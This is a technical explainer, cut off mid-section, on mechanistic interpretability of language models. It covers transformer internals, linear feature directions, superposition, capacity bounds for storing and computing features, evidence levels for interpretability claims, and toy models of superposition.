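# Internal mechanisms of large language models: circuits, superposition and linear concept representations

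## What happens inside a language model, and what counts as a mechanism

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, a probability that this piece comes next. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, often many billions of numbers, and nobody knows in advance what computation the weights will implement. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's goal as a complete account of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a less demanding standard, under which a study is mechanistic if it examines a model's weights and activations (the numbers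 the model computes while it processes an input) in relation to its behaviour.

Most of this work centres on the claims that models store concepts as directions in the space of their activations, that they store more concepts than this space has dimensions, and that small sets of connected components carry out particular tasks. All three claims concern what happens between input and output, so it helps to follow one text through a model first.

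### One forward pass

Take the prompt "Michelle and Barack". A model trained on ordinary English text will very likely continue with "Obama".

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. Suppose each word here is one token. A lookup table called the embedding replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The prompt is now three vectors, one per position.

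These vectors are the start of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

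$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever the embedding of "Barack" put there stays unless a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, freeing space in the stream.

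An attention block contains many attention heads, which work in parallel. They are the only components that move information between positions, so the vector at "Barack" can contain information about "Michelle" only if heads copy it there. At "Barack", a head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with a key vector from each position up to that point. A softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, and adds a linear transformation of that average to the stream at "Barack". Separate pairs of matrices therefore determine where the information comes from and what the head copies. In this prompt, a head might put most of its weight on "Michelle" and copy information related to the Obama family.

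The MLP works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron uses one row of $W_1$ to compute its activation, a single number that scales a fixed vector, the matching column of $W_2$. The block adds the scaled vector to the stream. A neuron might respond when "Barack" and the copied family information occur together, and its output vector might make "Obama" more likely.

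After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If the rescaling is held fixed, the logit for "Obama" is the sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each neuron, because the residual stream is itself a sum and the unembedding is linear.

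The shortest route through the model skips every layer and goes from embedding to unembedding. It uses only the current token, so it can contribute only how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues give "Barack" followed by "Obama" as an example of a pair this direct path helps predict. The head that copies from "Michelle" may therefore have nothing to do with the answer. The output is "Obama" either way, so we can't tell from the output alone which route produced it.

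### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "a surname comes next". Researchers disagree about what else the definition should require. Bereska and Gavves reserve the term for units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues say a feature should be causally relevant, so that turning it up or down changes what the model does. The working definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is roughly a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, though the paper warns against settling on any definition too early.

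A direction is a vector in activation space. A model represents a feature linearly if it stores the feature along one direction, with the feature's strength given by how far the activation extends that way. The whole activation is then approximately a weighted sum,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $\rho_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on input $x$ and $w_j$ is its direction. Only this last step is linear. The features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text, as Elhage and colleagues point out in the toy-model paper. The linear representation hypothesis comes in a weak form (some concepts work like this) and a strong one (all do). Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one.

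A circuit is a part of the model's computation graph. Its nodes are components such as heads and MLP blocks, or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. In the example, the chain from "Michelle" through a head and a neuron to the logit for "Obama" is one candidate circuit, and the direct path is a competing one. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a whole capability, which they define by a set of test prompts, while others trace the computation behind a single answer. Both groups are looking for the mechanism, which Barez and colleagues define as the organisation of activations, units and transformations that together produce a behaviour. A circuit diagram describes a mechanism, and the description can be wrong.

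### Where the ideas came from

The oldest idea here is the distributed representation, in which a network spreads a concept over several units. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers discussed such representations and Hinton showed that networks learn them by themselves. The idea that concepts correspond to directions came with word vectors. In 2013, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction.

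In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) turned this into a research programme. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, but stronger evidence for circuits. For instance, a neuron that detects curves has positive weights from earlier, simpler curve detectors arranged along the arc, each in the matching orientation. When the team set all the weights by hand according to this description, the copy behaved much like the original.

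Superposition came up as an oddity in one of the circuits, not as one of the three claims. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. They also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make circuits hard to read, since a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

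The 2021 framework paper extended the programme to language models, but only to tiny ones with at most two attention layers and no MLPs. It reports much less success in understanding MLPs. A one-layer attention-only model combines statistics about adjacent token pairs (the direct path) with patterns of the form "A … B C", such as "Michelle … Barack Obama", in which a head at B attends back to A and raises the probability of C. The paper also gives a reason to expect crowding in the residual stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another 100 have yet to read from it.

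### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

People often treat polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition. They aren't, and two neurons are enough to show why.

Suppose a model represents two features, "French" and "cooking", in a layer with two neurons and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no cut-off at zero. If each feature has its own neuron, French text gives the activation (1, 0) and text about cooking gives (0, 1). If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, French text gives (0.71, 0.71) and cooking gives (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally to French novels and English recipes, which makes it polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so both features can be read exactly. A French recipe gives the sum of the two activations, (0, 1.41). Its component along the French direction is 0 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 0.71, which is 1, and its component along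 the cooking direction is also 1.

This stops working with a third feature, because a plane cannot contain three directions that are all at right angles to each other. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings for the other two are then −0.5 instead of 0. This error is called interference. If all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when none of them is active.

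*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction by defining superposition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature's strength to a stated accuracy. The rotated pair fails the first condition. "Superposition" usually also implies that there are more features than dimensions. A separate theory of capacity addresses how many more there can be before interference makes the readings unreliable.

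In the residual stream, features can be expected not to line up with individual coordinates. Applying the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This singles out the neurons as axes (a "privileged basis") and gives features some reason to line up with them, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

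Polysemantic neurons have other possible explanations besides superposition and rotation. Bereska and Gavves list training noise, such as randomly switching off units, which can lead a network to store one feature redundantly across several neurons. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. A neuron that seems to respond to two unrelated things may also be responding to one thing that people have no word for. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features, but finding such neurons doesn't prove that features outnumber neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Researchers also disagree about how many neurons in large models are polysemantic.

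### How much a study can claim

A study can show that a feature is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it, or show that the model uses it without explaining how. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. The last column of the table below applies each level to an imagined feature, "this text is about politicians", in the earlier prompt.

| Level | What a study has to show | In "Michelle and Barack" |
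|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from activations better than a guess that ignores them | A probe (a small trained classifier) beats chance at spotting political text |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated type reads the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe explains 95% of the variance in the feature |
| L3, identification | The method recovers the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and scale | A direction learned from unlabelled activations matches the one along which the model stores the feature |
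| L4, functional substitution | Behaviour survives when a reconstruction replaces the activation | "Obama" keeps its probability after the swap |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing the direction lowers the logit for "Obama" by way of the neuron that supposedly reads it |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that played no part in building it | It gives the new logits in advance when "Hillary" replaces "Michelle" |

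A finding can meet a higher level of evidence without meeting the lower ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, which is evidence of causal influence. But other structures may also carry refusal, so the direction may not be the model's full representation of it. Their definition of a feature requires causal relevance, so it would exclude anything supported only by L1 or L2 evidence.

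Shi and colleagues review work that includes a real example for each level. L1 is easy to reach. Karvonen and colleagues tested probes on a chess-playing network with random, untrained weights, and the probes still scored 0.89 out of 1 on whether a player may castle, because castling rights correlate with the move number. On the trained network, linear probes scored 0.98 on the state of the board, which is a result at L2. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, are meant to reach L3. Nobody has a list of a language model's true directions to compare the learned directions with, so direct tests need synthetic data in which the experimenters chose the directions.

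The example for L4 is the replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built in 2025. It substitutes more readable parts for a model's MLPs and reproduces the original output exactly on a given prompt. The match is guaranteed because added terms correct the new parts' errors, so it leaves L6 open. Templeton and colleagues supplied L5 evidence in 2024 by forcing chosen dictionary entries in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, to fixed values. The outputs changed as the entries' labels suggested, but these were selected successes, and the researchers tuned the strength of each intervention by hand.

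So far, L6 is mostly a goal. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to reach it in 2026 by splitting the weights of a language model with about 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple pieces. On any given input, most of the pieces should be unimportant, and removing any combination of those should not affect the output. However, an automated search found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

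## Theory: how many concepts fit in a vector, and what it means for a concept to be a direction

Superposition helps a model only if later layers can still read the overlapping features. How many features fit into a layer therefore depends on how later layers read them. An example with two features is enough to show this.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a layer has a single dimension and must store two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Each is either 0 or 1, and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. Shi and colleagues work through a scheme that stores only the difference,

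$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

The activation is 1 when only the first feature is active, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are.

A ReLU decoder estimates $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It is right except when both features are active, where it returns zero for both. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the mean squared error for each feature is $p^2$. The variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, and the decoder therefore explains a share

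$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

of it. At $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear probe can score badly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly. The best linear decoder for $f_1$ is $\tfrac12 h + p$. At $p = 0.01$, it returns 0.51 instead of 1 when only the first feature is active, and −0.49 instead of 0 when only the second is. It explains exactly half of the variance of $f_1$, however rare the features are, because both features contribute equally to the variance of $h$ and a linear function can't treat positive and negative values differently.

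The alternative to sharing is to use the dimension only for $f_1$ and always predict 0 for $f_2$. The total error is then $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for sharing with the ReLU decoder. Sharing has a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is 50 times smaller. This is why nearly all theories of superposition assume sparse features, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

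### Interference among many features

If every feature in a 4,096-dimensional layer gets a random direction of length 1, the overlap (dot product) of two such directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016. When features far outnumber dimensions, no arrangement of unit vectors can bring the mean squared overlap much below one over the number of dimensions, which is about what random directions give.

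Suppose 50 features are active at strength 1 in a 4096-dimensional activation, and a probe reads an inactive feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. The result should be zero, but it is a sum of 50 small overlaps with random signs, with a typical size of $\sqrt{50/4096} \approx 0.11$. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the general form of this estimate, in which $k$ active features in $d$ dimensions produce interference of order $\sqrt{k/d}$.

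An active feature gives a reading of about 1, with a similar error, so a threshold of 0.5 is about 4.5 standard deviations from the typical reading of both active and inactive features. If the layer stores a million features, roughly three inactive ones cross the threshold on each input. Raising the threshold to 0.65 cuts these false alarms to about 0.002 per input, but about 0.03 active features per input then fall below it. Under these assumptions, 4,096 dimensions can hold a million on/off features with an error on fewer than one input in 25.

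The calculation assumes that the active features are chosen at random. If an adversary instead picks the 50 features (out of the million) whose directions overlap most with one probe, the overlaps average about 0.064 and add up to about 3.2, three times the reading of an active feature. In this case, interference grows in proportion to $k$ rather than $\sqrt{k}$.

Real text probably falls between these cases, since a topic activates many related features at once. How the model arranges those features therefore matters a great deal. Shi and colleagues point out that features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference, while features that often occur together may need more separation.

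### How much width each kind of reading needs

With unlimited numerical precision, a single number could store arbitrarily many on/off features, one per digit. Capacity is therefore an interesting question only when the precision or the decoder is limited.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that a vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can read each feature's strength from that sum.

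Many nearly perpendicular directions are easy to find. If every coordinate is randomly $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, the probability that a given pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Summing this bound over all pairs shows that $m$ directions with all overlaps below $\mu$ exist whenever $m < e^{d\mu^2/4}$. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1, and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ with overlaps below 0.2. The often-repeated claim that a layer has room for exponentially many features comes from calculations like this one, which only limit the overlap between pairs. With 50 active features and overlaps of up to 0.2, the errors could add up to 10.

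Keeping every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ whichever $k$ features are active. Putting this into the formula gives a width of order $k^2 \log m$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$. The number of stored features can still grow exponentially with the width, but the number of active features can grow only with the square root of the width.

Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer linear design does much better, even if the probe for a feature points in a different direction from the feature itself. The width must be at least of order

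$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}.$$

The proof puts the response of every probe to every feature in an $m \times m$ matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most $d$. A matrix of low rank can't have ones on the diagonal and tiny values everywhere else, so if $d$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some probe receives this much interference from at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of them shift its reading in the same direction, and an input that activates those $k$ together produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

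Basis pursuit, a nonlinear method, needs much less width. It finds the feature strengths that reproduce the activation exactly and have the smallest total absolute value. Classical results in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order $k \log(m/k)$ is enough for it to recover every feature exactly. However, basis pursuit has to solve an optimisation problem for each activation, while one MLP layer can only apply linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them.

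Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear probe doesn't reduce the order of the required width. These additions can't reverse the order of two inputs' scores, so they can't separate inputs that the linear score fails to separate. The ReLU helped in the example with two features because the goal there was a low average error. That decoder still fails when both features are active, but this rarely happens, so the average stays low. The theorem requires the probe to succeed on every input.

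Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, analyse the same kind of ReLU decoder under both standards, using it to identify which on/off features are active. For random inputs and suitable directions, it succeeds with high probability for up to order $d/\log m$ active features. If it has to work on every input, the limit falls to order $\sqrt d$.

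They also derive the exact limit for equiangular tight frames, the arrangements in which all pairs of directions overlap by the same, smallest possible amount. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions (if such a frame exists), each overlap would be about 1/64 and the limit would be 32 active features. In the worst case, 32 active features raise the reading of an inactive one to 32/64, while 31 others lower the reading of an active one to 33/64. A threshold between these values can still separate active features from inactive ones, but no threshold can do so in the worst case with 33 active features.

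The table shows what the formulas give for a million stored features of which 50 are active.

| Decoder | Inputs on which it must work | Width grows like | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with or without a threshold | Every set of 50 active features | $k^2 \log m$ | 550,000 |
| Linear with a well-chosen threshold | Nearly all random sets | $k \log m$ | 3,200 |
| Sparse optimisation | Nearly all random sets | $k \log(m/k)$ | 1,000 |

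At a width of 550,000, random directions are sure to work with an error below 0.5, though a better design might need a somewhat smaller width. The other two values come from formulas that Li and colleagues give for very large systems, so they are rough at this size. Even so, the required width depends far more on whether the guarantee must cover the worst case than on the number of stored features, which enters only through its logarithm.

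### Computing new features takes more room than storing them

A layer has to combine features as well as pass them on. To continue "Michelle and Barack", a model might need a neuron that responds only when two features are active together. For on/off features, a single neuron can compute this AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. But using one neuron for every pair of a million features would take about 500 billion neurons.

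*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how each neuron can help compute the ANDs of many pairs of features. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes activate these neurons too, but if few features are active, this happens rarely and the averaging dilutes its effect.

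For a fixed number of active features, a width of about $\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to compute the ANDs of all pairs of $m$ input features, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. But the logarithmic factors are large. In the simpler version, where each input feature has its own coordinate, the width grows with the eighth power of $\log m$, and Shi and colleagues calculate that this power alone is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features (with logarithms to base 2). The result therefore shows what is possible for enormous networks but is of little use for understanding layers of the size in use.

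Small reading errors build up when the computation repeats over many layers. Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a network of width about $m^{2/3}$ can imitate a deep circuit of width $m$ on all but a tiny share of sparse inputs.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how small a network can be. They consider a single architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of $N$ pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. Specifying one such list takes about $N \log N$ bits. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain at least that many bits.

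A layer of width $d$ has about $d^2$ weights. If each weight holds a constant number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, computing $N$ new features requires $d$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{N \log N}$. So $d$ neurons can compute at most order $d^2/\log d$ new features. For a width of 4,096, $d^2/\log d$ is about two million, before an unknown constant factor. The limit holds even if the network gets a fixed share (below half) of a suitable set of inputs wrong.

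Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit. It needs order $\sqrt N \log N$ neurons, makes no errors when at most two inputs are active, and keeps its outputs in superposition so that further layers can use them. Merely storing $N$ features takes order $\log N$ dimensions if the number of active features is fixed, which is exponentially less.

Adler and Shavit's bound applies to networks that must be able to learn any list of pairs. The network of Hänni and colleagues computes about $m^2/2$ ANDs, on the order of $d^4$, with a width $d$ of about $\sqrt m$. It can exceed the bound because it always computes the complete set of pairs, so its weights needn't specify which ones to compute. The bound probably suits arbitrary knowledge, such as which surname belongs to which first name, better than regular computation. Adler and Shavit's proofs cover only on/off features,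 and the resources their construction needs rise exponentially with the number of active features.

A guarantee for computation also has to specify what counts as success. Li and colleagues study threshold units that read the AND of each pair of features directly from a vector of random feature directions. They calculate how wide this vector must be, leaving aside the number of units. With the threshold halfway between the readings for one and two active features, the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero at a width of about $16k\log m$, while the probability of getting every output right goes to one at half that width. With the best thresholds, the widths are $4k\log m$ and $2k\log m$, respectively. These figures apply when stored features far outnumber active ones.

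The gap arises because the units share their inputs. If one inactive feature gets an unusually high reading, many of the pairs it belongs to go wrong together. Errors therefore come in rare, huge bursts, which raise the average without affecting most inputs. In one extreme simulation, with 1,024 active features out of $1024^{64}$, all 4,096 random draws gave correct outputs, although the expected number of errors was about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$. A low typical error therefore doesn't imply a low average error, and neither rules out inputs that give wrong outputs. If the guarantee has to cover every set of active features, the required width is again of order $k^2 \log m$.

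### Four versions of the linear representation hypothesis

All of these results take the feature directions as given. For a trained model, it is an open question whether such directions exist, and researchers mean different things when they say that they do. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims:

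- **Displacement:** switching a feature on adds roughly the same vector to the activation each time, as in the step from "king" to "queen". Steering relies on this version.
- **Decoding:** a linear function of the activation gives the feature's value. Probes test this version.
- **Superposition:** the whole activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength.
- **Subspace:** a feature may need a plane or a larger space, as with days of the week that lie on a circle.

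Displacement and decoding are easy to confuse because a steering vector and a probe are both lists of $d$ numbers. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores "cat" along $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and "happy" along $a_{\text{happy}} = (1, 1)$. These directions are 45 degrees apart, but the probes $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -1)$ and $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1)$ read both features without error because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction. However, using the "cat" probe as a steering vector, which means adding $(1, -1)$ to the activation, raises the "cat" reading by 2 and lowers the "happy" reading by 1.

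Garg and colleagues show that every reading can stay accurate even when all features have nearly parallel directions and each probe is almost at right angles to its own feature. A high cosine similarity between two feature directions therefore does not prove that the features interfere. If all directions and probes must have a length close to 1, these arrangements are no longer possible, and each feature's direction nearly coincides with its probe.

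A feature can be decodable in a weak or a strong sense. It is weakly decodable if some flat boundary separates the inputs that have it from those that don't, however narrow the gap. Hänni and colleagues prove that this may not be enough for further computation, because some pairs of features are weakly decodable but no single MLP layer can make their AND weakly decodable. They therefore use the strong sense, which requires the value read off for each feature to lie within a fixed error of its true value.

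### Which representations count as the same

Yao and colleagues distinguish the versions by which changes to a representation leave a claim intact. Suppose every activation $h$ becomes $Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed shift. A displacement $v$ then becomes $Av$. To give the same readings, a probe $w$ must become $(A^{\top})^{-1}w$, with its bias adjusted to cancel the shift. If $A$ stretches the first of two coordinates by a factor of ten, the displacement $(1, 1)$ becomes $(10, 1)$ and the probe $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.1, 1)$. The probe's response to the displacement stays 2, but the cosine similarity between the two drops from 1 to about 0.2.

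None of the four versions requires angles or lengths to be meaningful, but much of the evidence does. Rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling the space leaves cosine similarities unchanged, but stretching it unevenly changes them. Even uniform rescaling changes the strength of a steering vector. Any study that reports such numbers therefore relies on a choice of geometry, whether or not that choice is stated.

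In some parts of a transformer, the choice of how to measure angles has no basis in what the model computes. An attention head uses queries and keys only through their dot products. In standard attention, one can therefore transform all queries by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the keys, which changes the angles between keys but not the model's outputs. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that behave identically. This particular transformation doesn't change the residual stream, so the objection doesn't apply there.

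One reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that drawing a more general conclusion requires showing that the geometry is stable across training runs, which researchers seldom do.

Another option is to choose a geometry openly. Park, Choe and Veitch did this in 2024, in work that treats reading a concept, intervening on it and the subspace it occupies as separate notions. Their causal inner product redefines angles so that concepts that can vary independently of each other are at right angles. In general, an inner product $\langle x, y\rangle = x^{\top} M y$ turns a stored direction $a$ into the probe $Ma$. In the example with "cat" and "happy", the matrix

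$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

puts the two stored directions at right angles and converts each into its correct probe. With a suitable inner product, reading and intervening thus become two uses of the same direction.

It is unclear whether the inner product reflects something the model has learned. Yao and colleagues cite Golechha and colleagues, who point out that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, and that whitening (rescaling the data so that it varies equally in all directions) can produce the same pattern. Finding unrelated concepts at right angles is therefore weak evidence about the concepts.

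### Why training might produce directions

Part of the answer lies in the model's last step. Each logit is the dot product of the final activation $h$ with a word's unembedding vector $u$, so for any two words $a$ and $b$,

$$\log \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h.$$

A model can make "queen" more likely than "king" only by moving the final activation along the difference between their unembedding vectors. Training on next-token prediction therefore pushes any property that determines which of two words is more likely into a linearly readable form by the end of the network.

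This argument doesn't explain directions in the middle layers. Garg and colleagues explain those with an argument quoted from the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues. A neuron first computes a linear function of its input, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, whereas a feature stored in some other way would take further processing. Both arguments give reasons why directions would be useful, but neither proves that training produces them for every feature, or that it favours one version of the hypothesis over the others.

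### Finding unknown directions

Even if a model does store its features as directions, its activations may not reveal which ones. Suppose a layer stores "French" along $w_1$ and "cooking" along $w_2$, with strengths $f_1$ and $f_2$. The directions $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 - w_2$, with strengths $(f_1 + f_2)/2$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/2$, reproduce every activation just as well:

$$f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 = \tfrac{f_1+f_2}{2}(w_1 + w_2) + \tfrac{f_1-f_2}{2}(w_1 - w_2).$$

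These descriptions reconstruct the activations equally well, but sparsity can distinguish them if many texts have only one of the two features. A French novel needs one direction in the original description and two in the other, so a method that penalizes extra active directions will select the original. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on the individual strengths removes most of the freedom to mix directions, leaving only their order and sign undetermined. But if French and cooking always occurred together at equal strength, the activations would vary only along $w_1 + w_2$, and no method could recover the two directions from them.

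The formal results depend heavily on such assumptions. According to Shi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that one variant of the sparse autoencoder finds the true features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. Cui and colleagues found the same year that, in the settings they analysed, the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only under very strict sparsity conditions. Nobody can check these assumptions directly in a language model, because its true features are unknown. A recognisable meaning doesn't show that a dictionary entry is a true feature, because a blend of two related features may have one too.

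### Whether trained models use this capacity

Capacity theorems show that suitable weights exist or that smaller networks can't perform the task, but they don't show which weights training finds. They also assume that features are sparse, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a large share of the features in real networks is sparse. Researchers dispute whether superposition occurs in MLP neurons.

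A successful probe doesn't show that a model has learned a concept or uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random, untrained weights lets a linear probe read the AND of every pair of sparse input features. The probe adds a neuron's activation if the two features' weights into it have the same sign, and subtracts it otherwise. The network hasn't learned any of these combinations, and no later layer uses them. The same effect might explain Marks's 2024 finding that probes can read arbitrary XORs from language models, that is, whether exactly one of two unrelated concepts is present. For the same reason, Hänni and colleagues caution that a model may use only some of the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

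Some indirect evidence suggests that trained models compute in superposition. A model that computes this way should correct small errors. In 2023, Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, barely affect its output. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction.

Another sign is how loss (prediction error) falls as models get wider. The squared overlap of random directions averages $1/d$, so if interference limits a model's performance, its loss should fall in proportion to $1/d$ as its width $d$ grows. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues tested this in 2025 on openly available language models and found that loss falls in proportion to $1/d^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the predicted exponent of 1. However, the analysis covers only the output matrix and treats individual tokens as the features,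 so it doesn't establish that interference causes the loss in the rest of the network.

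## Small networks trained on simple tasks

Researchers can train a small network on features they chose and then inspect every weight. Such experiments can show whether training produces superposition and whether researchers can recover a network's whole algorithm.

### Squeezing features into too few dimensions

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a network compresses $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, with $m < n$, and then tries to restore them:

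$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and the network uses the same directions to store features and to read them back. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where the importance $I_i$ is the weight given to errors on feature $i$. The experiments vary $S$ and $I_i$.

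A network with five features and two dimensions stores more of the features as they become sparser. If all features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse the features are.

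The loss explains why. When a single feature is active at full strength, it comes to

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second grows with interference. But the ReLU turns negative values into zero, so directions that point away from each other add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps. Interference then raises the loss mainly when several features are active together, which is rare when features are sparse.

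The switch from dropping a feature to overlapping it is sudden. Take the earlier example of two features in one dimension, each active with probability $p$, but now with random strengths and with importances 1 and $I \le 1$. Storing them in opposite directions with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias costs $p^2(1+I)/6$. Dropping the second and always guessing its mean costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Overlap is therefore cheaper when

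$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I},$$

which is about 0.57 for equal importance and 0.16 if the second feature matters a tenth as much. At the threshold, the better weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues compared closed-form losses of this kind with trained networks, ten for each combination of sparsity and importance, and saw the same abrupt boundary in both.

Larger networks arrange their features in regular shapes. To find them, the researchers measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets,

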